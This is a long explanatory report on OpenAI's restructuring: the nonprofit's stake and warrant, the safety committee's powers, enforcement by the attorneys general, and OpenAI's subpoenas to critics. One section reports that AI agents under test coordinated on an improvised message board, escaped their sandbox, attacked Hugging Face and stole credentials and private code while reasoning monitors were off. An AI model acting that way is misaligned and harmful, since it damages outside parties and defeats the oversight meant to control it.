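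Paragraph 12 is about ChatGPT's current users. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable". OpenAI then agreed to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", but did not commit to any particular measure.

### The nonprofit's stake

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might receive about $30 billion. That was 19 percent of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation from the previous October, and about 9 percent of the $340 billion valuation at which it was by then reportedly trying to raise money. The nonprofit eventually received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion.

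The rise from $30 billion to $130 billion overstates how much the nonprofit's terms improved, because OpenAI was by then worth $500 billion. At that value, a 19 percent stake would have been worth $95 billion and a 9 percent stake $45 billion, so the better percentage gained the nonprofit between $35 billion and $85 billion. OpenAI's growth accounted for the rest. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not for Private Gain.

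The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit should have received more than half of the company rather than 26 percent, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He valued control alone at 20 to 40 percent and added the profits above the caps. His estimate depends heavily on AGI being enormously valuable.

Bracy complained that no independent appraiser had confirmed the nonprofit received fair value. The Delaware Department of Justice said fair treatment of the nonprofit was one of its three aims. But it did not announce what its adviser, Moelis, thought the nonprofit's rights were worth, so the public cannot check whether the price was fair.

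The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. According to OpenAI, the further the price exceeds that level then, the more shares the nonprofit receives.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the warrant could bring the nonprofit hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI became worth $5 trillion, ten times its value at closing. By OpenAI's description, however, the warrant would only begin to pay at roughly that point. The terms may provide for a large payment as soon as the share price passes the target, or the report may be wrong.

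Not for Private Gain feared that the warrant would make the nonprofit favor speed when caution would serve the public better, and that this could influence the safety committee. The concern comes from the warrant's all-or-nothing target. If the share price grows by 17 percent a year, it will be about 10.5 times higher after 15 years, and the warrant will pay. If it grows by 15 percent a year, it will be about 8 times higher, and the warrant will be worth nothing, although the nonprofit's ordinary shares would still be worth more than $1 trillion. The nonprofit could therefore lose a great deal of money if growth slows slightly, and its own committee can slow the company down.

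The mission-only rule does not entirely remove this incentive, because a director might sincerely believe that a richer nonprofit could do more for humanity. But the effect on any one release is probably small. Committee members do not receive the money themselves, a delay of a few months would hardly affect the share price in 2040, and a serious accident could destroy the warrant's value. The old structure also gave the nonprofit a reason to want enormous growth, since it would have received all returns above the caps.

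### The three structures compared

The table draws mainly on the comparison that Not for Private Gain published in November 2025.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty on safety and security | Mission first | Balance mission and profit | Mission only |
| Directors' duty on other matters | Mission first | Balance mission and profit | Balance mission and profit |
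| Nonprofit's power | Manages the company | Votes as a minority shareholder | Appoints all directors, approves safety decisions, can veto major changes |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Reaches the whole business through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | Reaches the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
| Independent majority on the board | Yes | No commitment | Yes, with the PBC's board judging independence |
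| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No provision | PBC can sell it, and Microsoft has rights until 2032 |
| Stop-and-assist promise | Yes | No provision | Yes, but not in the PBC's certificate |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2 percent (reported), plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion (reported), or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Nonprofit's charitable work | Little | Health care, education and science | $25 billion pledged for health and for protecting society against AI risks |

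The outcome is better than the December plan on most points, but neither reserves AGI for the nonprofit, and the directors' duty outside safety is the same in both. The outcome compares much less favorably with the 2019 structure, although the nonprofit's board had not used its powers under that structure very effectively.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The loss of the profit caps matters most if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined. Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI to model a case in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that, and most of the rest would have gone to the nonprofit. Under the stakes set in October 2025, Microsoft would hold about $8.3 trillion and the nonprofit about $8 trillion, before counting the warrant or any new shares.

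The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does only moderately well. Court records in Musk's case show that under the old structure, investors had to receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the remaining returns. If OpenAI had paid out $200 billion in total, the nonprofit might have received about $4 billion from its reported 2 percent. With a 26 percent stake, it would receive $52 billion.

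So the nonprofit gave up most of a very large but unlikely fortune in exchange for a larger share of a more probable one. That trade might be reasonable for a typical charity, but it is harder to justify for one whose purpose is that AGI should benefit everyone, because the profit caps were meant for the case in which AGI produced extraordinary wealth. Altman once said that if OpenAI captured that much value, it "is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

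The nonprofit also lost its special position on AGI, which Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI at all. Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring, but agreed to it in return for new terms. It now has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models that reach AGI, as Fortune reported when the deal closed. An independent panel of experts will verify any announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

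The safety committee can still halt an AGI model before OpenAI releases it, but it oversees only the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates", which do not include Microsoft. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours it was hard to see how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefited humanity while licensing it to a company it did not control. Not for Private Gain called the change a "poignant loss", though it accepted that keeping AGI under the nonprofit would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

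The nonprofit can no longer tell the company what to do, except on safety. It can replace the PBC's directors, but their successors would be just as free to put profit first, as the critics had warned in May. The nonprofit therefore cannot dictate much of what it means for AGI to benefit everyone, such as who gets access and at what price.

Fried and Reiter see much less change. They argue that people whom investors did not choose still control the company and remain free to sacrifice profit on any issue. This is compatible with the critics' view, because the nonprofit's directors still have the power to put the mission first, but those who run the PBC no longer have a duty to do so except on safety.

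Fried and Reiter worry that the nonprofit might use its powers badly rather than too little. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent board was supposed to protect the company's social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 the board announced that it would stop licensing sales in Israel. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, the opposite of what the board wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned and several safety-minded researchers later left.

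Two cases are not much evidence, and Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off with such a board at OpenAI. Their argument may favor the safety committee's new role. Dismissing Altman was the most drastic step the nonprofit's board could take, whereas the committee can use its smaller power to delay one model and ask for more tests, and can do so more often.

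## Can the agreements be enforced, and has OpenAI kept them?

The attorneys general can enforce the agreements, but the groups that pressed for them cannot. By December 2026 OpenAI had met most of the terms that outsiders can check, including appointing a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It is much harder to tell whether the PBC's directors ignore profit in safety decisions, as they must. Critics doubt it, mainly because OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company in July 2026. Bonta sued over the attack in November, but under unfair competition and nuisance law rather than the agreement.

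### Who can go to court

The California Attorney General's memorandum is between Bonta, acting for the people of the state, and the nonprofit. Its terms apply only to them, so a critic who found a breach could do little more than report it to Bonta's office. If Bonta decided to act, he would go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

The PBC is not a party, although most of the terms concern its behavior. If the PBC broke a term, Bonta would have to pursue the nonprofit, which could replace the PBC's directors or enforce the certificate and the contracts between the two. Almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would in effect be taking action against themselves.

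The memorandum sets no penalties. A judge who found a breach would probably order OpenAI to do what it had promised, such as publish a report or appoint a director. That works for terms with a clear test, but less well for the mission-only rule on safety, because Bonta would have to prove what the directors had in mind. In November 2025 Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of the safety committee's reasons for important decisions. California's memorandum does not require them.

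Bonta's promise not to object to the restructuring holds only if OpenAI did not leave out any fact that mattered to his review, and if its business has not changed in a way that made the information it gave him out of date. He also recorded that he was relying solely on OpenAI's information and promises, and that he gave up none of his rights.

If he learned that OpenAI had withheld an estimate that the nonprofit's old rights were worth twice as much as its new stake, his promise would no longer bind him, and he could challenge the restructuring in court. A judge would probably hesitate to undo a deal that many investors had relied on. An order giving the nonprofit more shares would be more realistic, and Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar have warned investors that a court could order this.

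A court would probably apply the condition about changes to OpenAI's business only to the period before the restructuring closed. The condition covers any material change to the company's "business, condition, operations, or otherwise", and OpenAI has changed a great deal since October 2025. But Bonta was agreeing not to object to a transaction that closed the next day, and if the condition still applied after closing, OpenAI's ordinary growth could reopen the restructuring at any time.

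Enforcement therefore depends largely on who the two attorneys general are. OpenAI cannot end California's memorandum alone, but a later attorney general could agree to end it or choose not to enforce it. After the deal, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### What the critics objected to

Some critics rejected the outcome on the day OpenAI announced it. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen said subordinating the nonprofit to the for-profit company was "impermissible". In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest", since the same people could sit on both boards. Aguilar said the deal did not change the for-profit company's influence over the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it.

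Former employee Steven Adler wanted a more independent safety committee. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the terms gave the committee a "pretty active role", but he thought its value would depend on who its members were, how active they were and their relationship to OpenAI.

Bonta replied that his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first. He promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. The states also tried to limit the overlap between the boards, but their measures limit it more on the safety committee than on the nonprofit's full board, where a large majority of directors still sit on both boards.

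That majority matters because the full board holds most of the nonprofit's other powers, including appointing the PBC's directors. An attorney general could sue the nonprofit's directors for using these powers to benefit investors, but would need evidence of their motives.

### Independence and unpublished documents

The PBC's board decides which of its own directors count as independent. In July 2026 OpenAI added the CEOs of two banks that are its customers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, Not for Private Gain reported that six of the nine people who sit on both boards had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The PBC's board has an independent majority if only employees and managers are disqualified, since Altman is the only one on it, but not if large customer relationships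 also disqualify directors.

The safety committee's powers depend on the September 2024 board resolution and the contract that gives the committee its approval right over the PBC, neither of which OpenAI has published. The memorandum requires that right to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but outsiders do not know what that practice was.

For example, if the committee used to review only finished models before release, OpenAI could argue that the committee has no say over how staff test unreleased ones. Bonta could answer that the resolution covers "model development and deployment", which should include testing. Because the public cannot check the contract's wording, as Bonta can, critics have no way to show that the committee failed to stop something it had the power to stop.

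Bracy and Aguilar also pointed out that the PBC's certificate does not define "safety and security". The memorandum partly fills this gap by including everything the committee does in the term, but the PBC's board must still judge whether a decision that never reaches the committee is about safety.

The term on the Charter requires the PBC only to publish the document, which is still on OpenAI's website. Not for Private Gain therefore counted this term as met in September, although OpenAI had said little about how it would apply the stop-and-assist promise. If a rival came close to building AGI and OpenAI kept competing, Bonta could argue that the PBC was ignoring its own principles. OpenAI could reply that it had promised only to publish them, and that no rival met the Charter's conditions.

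The mission is also a vague standard for a court. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, notes that leading AI companies all say they will benefit humanity, and quotes Google DeepMind and Anthropic alongside OpenAI. A judge could easily tell whether a charity had sold its hospital, but would find it much harder to decide whether releasing a model benefited humanity.

### How dilution could weaken the nonprofit

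Shareholders need a two-thirds vote to remove a PBC director. Fried and Reiter count only shares the nonprofit does not hold. Not for Private Gain assumed that the nonprofit's ordinary shares would count too, which would make it harder to remove a director the nonprofit supported.

On that second reading, if each share has one vote and the nonprofit votes its entire 26 percent stake against removal, the other shareholders hold the remaining 74 percent. They would need about 90 percent of their own votes to reach 66.7 percent of the total.

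The requirement falls as OpenAI issues new shares and the nonprofit's percentage shrinks. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If it issued new shares for the whole amount, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26 percent to about 22.3 percent, according to Not for Private Gain.

| Nonprofit's stake | Share of all other stock needed to remove a director |
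|---|---|
| 26 percent | 90 percent |
| 22.3 percent | 86 percent |
| 15 percent | 78 percent |
| 10 percent | 74 percent |
| None | 67 percent |

Even at 10 percent, removal would require most of the large investors to agree, and the nonprofit could appoint a replacement immediately. If Fried and Reiter are right about which shares count, removal always requires two-thirds of the other shares, regardless of dilution. Dilution therefore hurts the nonprofit more as an investor than as the company's controller, because the Class N stock keeps its voting power when the PBC issues ordinary shares.

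### Five ways to judge OpenAI

In November 2025 Not for Private Gain named five indicators that would show over the next year whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously:

1. Directors on both boards keep their two roles apart.
2. The nonprofit appoints a new independent director with relevant expertise.
3. It appoints an independent and qualified chief executive.
4. It gives the Safety and Security Committee staff and other resources.
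5. OpenAI tells the public more.

In early September 2026, Not for Private Gain published a second review, covering 20 commitments in the agreements. It marked five as met and eight as "presumed" to be met, usually because nobody had reported a breach. It marked three as potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the PBC's duty to provide the nonprofit with resources, and the independent majority on the PBC's board. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The group campaigned against the restructuring and is not neutral, but it gave OpenAI credit on several points and explained each mark.

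### A new director, but no chief executive

OpenAI did best on the second indicator. On 9 September 2026, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. This was seven weeks before the deadline for it to have a second director who does not sit on the PBC's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he can attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot vote.

Christiano has the expertise that critics had asked for. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. He kept his government post as a technical adviser and will recuse himself in that role from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

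OpenAI met this term but left the overlap between the boards almost unchanged. The memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" means one of the existing directors had to leave the PBC's board. OpenAI appointed a new director instead, so nine people still sit on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that this met the minimum, but raised the suspicion that OpenAI timed the appointment to improve its image after the July attack.

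Christiano's appointment probably matters more on the safety committee. If the committee's three other members from November 2025 have stayed and it decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano together need one other member's vote to halt a model, whereas Kolter previously needed two.

OpenAI had made less progress on the third indicator. As of early September, more than ten months after the restructuring, the nonprofit had no chief executive. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads its work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life sciences grants. Not for Private Gain considered them good appointments, but their job is to give money away, not to oversee the PBC.

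### What the safety committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's case in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" that OpenAI delay a model, and that its requests for more information had led to other delays. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

This matters because the nonprofit's oversight could have been purely formal. But Kolter did not say in his testimony which models OpenAI delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. The company may have accepted the delays without resistance because it respects the committee, or because they did it little harm. The committee has not publicly blocked a release that OpenAI's management was determined to make, so outsiders do not know how the arrangement would work in a serious conflict.

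Whether the committee has enough resources is more doubtful. Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help oversee the PBC. The nonprofit's chair, Taylor, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked about safety research, so he may have meant only that the nonprofit employs no researchers. Still, his description leaves out the final authority over safety that the agreements give the nonprofit.

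The *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far, on the known facts, in treating poor staffing as a breach of the agreement. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs, but the nonprofit has no specific duty to hire anyone and could borrow employees from the PBC. Critics want the committee to have its own staff because borrowing employees would make it depend on the people it is supposed to check.

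### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack raised the hardest questions about the committee. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. About 1,200 of its AI agents found a way to communicate with one another. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole internal credentials and copied private code.

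According to Not for Private Gain's account, OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

- **May:** Staff noticed agents from separate sandboxes communicating on an improvised message board but did not understand its significance.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
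- **Mid-July:** OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made it public.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its tools for monitoring models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. It has since published technical and independent reports on the attack. It said the safety committee would oversee its investigation but has not disclosed what the committee knew beforehand.

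The attack does not prove that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule. The rule binds the PBC's directors, but staff seem to have made the decisions to continue and resume the tests. Employees can also make bad safety decisions without thinking about profit. A breach would be easier to show if the directors had known about the earlier warnings and let the tests go on to avoid delaying a product, but no public evidence shows that they did.

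There is stronger evidence that OpenAI's safety policies had fallen behind its models. As of September, OpenAI had last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. The framework did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also set no specific safeguards for models with "critical" abilities, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then rated the hacking abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released, as critical before it had written the safeguards.

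OpenAI did pause some of Astra's training and testing, and in August it promised to update the framework. In May it had published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. California can fine OpenAI for breaking that policy, but Not for Private Gain found it weaker than the first. For example, it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level in certain areas. The safety committee's authority does not depend on either policy, so the committee could still demand the stricter standard.

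### Do the directors keep their roles apart?

OpenAI has not disclosed how its directors handle their two sets of duties or whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. The known evidence concerns the directors' private investments. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras, and D'Angelo was also on the safety committee. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total.

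These interests do not show that the contract was bad for OpenAI, which needs enormous numbers of chips, and directors can deal with a conflict by disclosing it and not voting. But the agreements require "robust" policies on conflicts of interest, and OpenAI has not published the details of its policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three followed it. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the contract, as Lia Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

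### What OpenAI has published

The PBC does not appear to have published its first annual report on the mission by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. OpenAI could argue that "annually" means once in each calendar year, which would give it until the end of December, but the more natural deadline was 28 October.

The first report may not settle much when it comes. Ebrahim (2026) of Tufts University points out that a PBC's board decides how to weigh the interests it must consider and what to report about them. Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report what the safety committee knew before the attack, what staff the committee has, and how OpenAI would carry out the stop-and-assist promise. The agreements do not require the report to include any of this.

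In November 2025 the group had also asked OpenAI to publish the terms of the nonprofit's warrant and the 2024 resolution on the committee's powers, and by September it was still asking for the resolution. The states may know much more, because OpenAI's executives must be available to meet with them regularly, but nothing about those meetings is public either.

OpenAI's critics also accuse it of dropping safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings over the years and found that the word "safely" disappeared when the company restructured. Ebrahim told Fortune that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither mission mentioned it.

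This change probably does not break the agreements. They protect the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not for Private Gain found no change to that mission since the restructuring. Ebrahim's concern also applies less to safety decisions than to the rest of the business, because the PBC's certificate has a separate rule for safety. But a mission that named safety would have helped an attorney general challenge a decision outside the committee's remit.

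### The nonprofit's money

At the end of 2025 the nonprofit's holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made the nonprofit the largest charity in the United States. The total included $26.8 billion for rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, whose value OpenAI had not disclosed when the deal closed.

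The nonprofit gave about $41 million in grants during 2025, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. That comparison is a little unfair because it had held the new stake for only two months and shares in a private company are hard to sell. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The agreements set no minimum for its spending. A private foundation of the same size would normally have to spend about 5 percent a year, or more than $8 billion, but that rule does not apply to OpenAI's nonprofit.

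Not for Private Gain thought the pace of spending was hard to reconcile with Altman's prediction that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If AGI is that close, money spent on preparing society for it is worth more now than in ten years. The group also worried that the nonprofit would pay for things the PBC should fund itself. In June 2026, for instance, the nonprofit helped found RAISE US, a program to help American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying their shares from their businesses.

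OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the federal government a 5 percent stake. It has not said whether it would issue new shares, which would dilute every owner, or hand over some of the nonprofit's. If the shares came from the nonprofit, the charity alone would give up equity for the whole company's political bargain, and Bonta would have a strong reason to object.

### A stock market listing

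OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing.

The nonprofit's veto over new voting stock gives some protection, as does its duty to notify the attorneys general before it agrees to weaken its Class N rights. But selling ordinary shares to the public would not require this notice if it left those rights intact, so the agreements would give Bonta and Jennings no special chance to review the listing.

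In July 2026 Bracy and Aguilar asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks of its structure. They argued that investors might not realize that a charity controlled the company and had a legal duty to put its mission first.

This is a clever use of securities law, because OpenAI would have to describe the nonprofit's powers accurately or risk lawsuits from investors. It could also make public some of the documents critics have been asking for. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, who might read about the nonprofit's power to halt a model and press OpenAI to limit that power.

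### Calls to reopen the agreements

EyesOnOpenAI never accepted the outcome and repeatedly asked Bonta to act after the restructuring. In May 2026, the month of the verdict in Musk's case, the critics behind the *OpenAI Report Card* also wrote to him that the boards lacked safeguards for independent oversight. EyesOnOpenAI still wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets, which it values at at least $180 billion. It argues that the dispute will remain a "potential liability" for OpenAI's investors until Bonta intervenes.

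The verdict did not prevent this, since the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. The memorandum is a bigger obstacle. Bonta can enforce its terms, but moving the assets to another charity would mean undoing the arrangement he accepted. He would probably need to show that OpenAI had misled him or that the nonprofit's directors had seriously breached their duties.

Bracy and Aguilar revealed on 22 July that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in response to a public records request from the coalition, but they did not mention its subject. In September the office announced an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, and on 30 September it served OpenAI with a subpoena. In June, Stan (2026) had reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child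 protection.

The California Attorney General's Office sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its PBC on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the attack resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

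Unfair competition law probably suits Bonta better than the memorandum in this case. He can ask for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of profits and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. Misleading the public about safeguards can be enough to break the law, so he does not have to prove why the directors made a decision.

According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic had indeed reported that its own models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and The Information had reported that a Meta model hacked another company during testing. But Not for Private Gain considered OpenAI's case the most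 serious, partly because so many agents coordinated their actions.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, the regular meetings and "timely information" that OpenAI promised in October 2025 did not give his office what it needed after a serious accident. Through the lawsuit, he could ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over the safety committee's records, which might show whether the committee knew about the escaped agents before the attack and what it did about them.

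## What did OpenAI's subpoenas demand, and were they justified?

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven groups that had criticized it. It issued the subpoenas in Musk's lawsuit, mostly in August 2025, while the attorneys general were still deciding whether to accept the restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were paying the groups. It had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, but it was much harder to justify demanding the names of all the groups' funders, everything they had written about OpenAI's structure and, from Encode, everything about a California AI safety bill.

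### Who received them

By October 2025, Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, could count seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas:

- **Encode** had filed the brief asking Gonzalez Rogers to stop the restructuring. It also helped organize the Not for Private Gain letters and the open letter of August 2025.
- **Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)** had helped lead Not for Private Gain through its lawyer, Tyler Whitmer.
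- **The Midas Project** had organized the open letter, which drew more than 10,000 signatures. With the Tech Oversight Project, it had also published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page account of OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit into a commercial company.
- **Ekō**, an online campaign group, had run a public campaign to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission.
- **The San Francisco Foundation** had led the coalition that petitioned Bonta.
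- **The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI)** had sponsored AB 501, a state bill that, as KQED reported, would have blocked the restructuring until lawmakers amended it.
- **The Future of Life Institute** works on large-scale risks from AI and is not known mainly for campaigning on the restructuring. Musk gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, so it had the clearest past link to him.

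OpenAI also served three people individually: Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel; Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee; and Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president. A subpoena addressed to a person can reach private texts and emails that the organization does not hold. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) dated Calvin's subpoena to early August. A sheriff's deputy delivered it as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. On 19 August a man knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma with two 15-page subpoenas, but Johnston was away and received them by email. The Future of Life Institute received its own subpoena on 2 October.

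### The nine requests to Encode

Calvin waited to describe the demands in full until Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53, the California AI transparency bill that Encode had worked on. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. On 10 October he wrote on X that OpenAI had asked for his private communications about SB 53. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded by publishing the list of requests, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) transcribed in *OpenAI #15*.

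| Request | What OpenAI asked for | Only about Musk, Meta or their associates? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Any part Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute played in Encode's work on OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, except for the institute |
| 3 | Encode's communications with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, except for the institute |
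| 4 | Gifts, grants, loans or investments from Musk or his companies, direct or indirect | Yes |
| 5 | All funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | Everything on OpenAI's governance or structure and any change to it | No |
| 7 | Everything on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI, including any involvement by Musk | No |
| 8 | Any part Musk played in the August 2025 open letter | Yes |
| 9 | Musk's February 2025 bid for OpenAI, or any other attempt to buy it | Mostly |

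Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him, which would answer most of the requests about Musk.

Encode did have documents of the kinds sought in requests 5, 6 and 7. SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Encode helped draft it. Handing over everything Encode held on the bill would have meant disclosing Calvin's messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees while the legislature was still debating it. OpenAI was also lobbying on the bill. It had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice.

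The Midas Project's subpoena, which Kwon also published, did not mention SB 53. Like Encode's, it included questions about Musk and Meta and demands for the identities of all funders and all documents on OpenAI's governance. It also included a request about possible investment in OpenAI by any for-profit entity. Johnston said that in practice OpenAI was asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of the former employees had talked to the Midas Project in confidence for *The OpenAI Files*, so full compliance would have revealed their identities to OpenAI.

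OpenAI reportedly wanted documents from LASST on AB 501, which at least concerned the restructuring. It also wanted documents on SB 1047, an AI safety bill unrelated to the restructuring that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, before OpenAI published its plan.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI countersued Musk in April 2025, describing his lawsuits, posts and bid as one "relentless" campaign and asking the court to stop him and hold him responsible for the damage (OpenAI, 2025). Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims go ahead in August. If Musk had also been paying nonprofits to attack OpenAI, the payments could have been evidence of the same campaign.

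Court papers that month showed that Musk had privately approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance his $97.4 billion bid, as Fortune (2025) reported. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent, but Musk's approach to one of OpenAI's largest competitors made it plausible that he had approached OpenAI's critics too.

OpenAI had the most reason to be suspicious of CANI, which had sponsored a bill that threatened OpenAI's plans but was too new to have disclosed its funders in tax filings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups kept avoiding the question of who funded them. She wanted to know whether their backers owned stakes in competitors. The public has an interest in knowing too, because a bill funded by a competitor deserves more scrutiny than one funded by a charity.

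However, some of OpenAI's evidence about CANI was poor. CANI's chair, Jeffrey Gardner, lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC, which OpenAI took as a sign of a link to Musk. The owners, an elderly couple, said they had named the company after the street's old name. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that OpenAI called Gardner a "prop" used to hide the real identity of one of its opponents.

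Kwon defended the subpoenas in two statements on X. He wrote that Encode, whose funding "has not been fully disclosed", was among the first outsiders to file in support of Musk. He found it surprising that a safety group would side with Musk, and argued that a group that joins active litigation is "subject to standard legal processes". He said that a subpoena is not an accusation and that a group with no relevant documents could say so. He added that deputies commonly serve papers as a part-time job and that the one who came to Calvin's home had called ahead.

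Kwon's second statement addressed groups that had not filed in the case. He wrote that several organizations, some of them new, had run campaigns "backing [Musk's] opposition to OpenAI's restructure", and that this raised questions about their funding and any coordination with Musk. He also said that asking for "all" documents was standard and that lawyers on both sides then negotiate the requests down.

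Kwon's point about wording accurately describes litigation between large companies, where each side asks for too much because it expects the other to refuse part of it. But this works less well when one side is a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars and the other has three full-time employees, or one. Smaller groups may have to pay a lawyer just to learn that they can say no, and they have nothing to demand in return.

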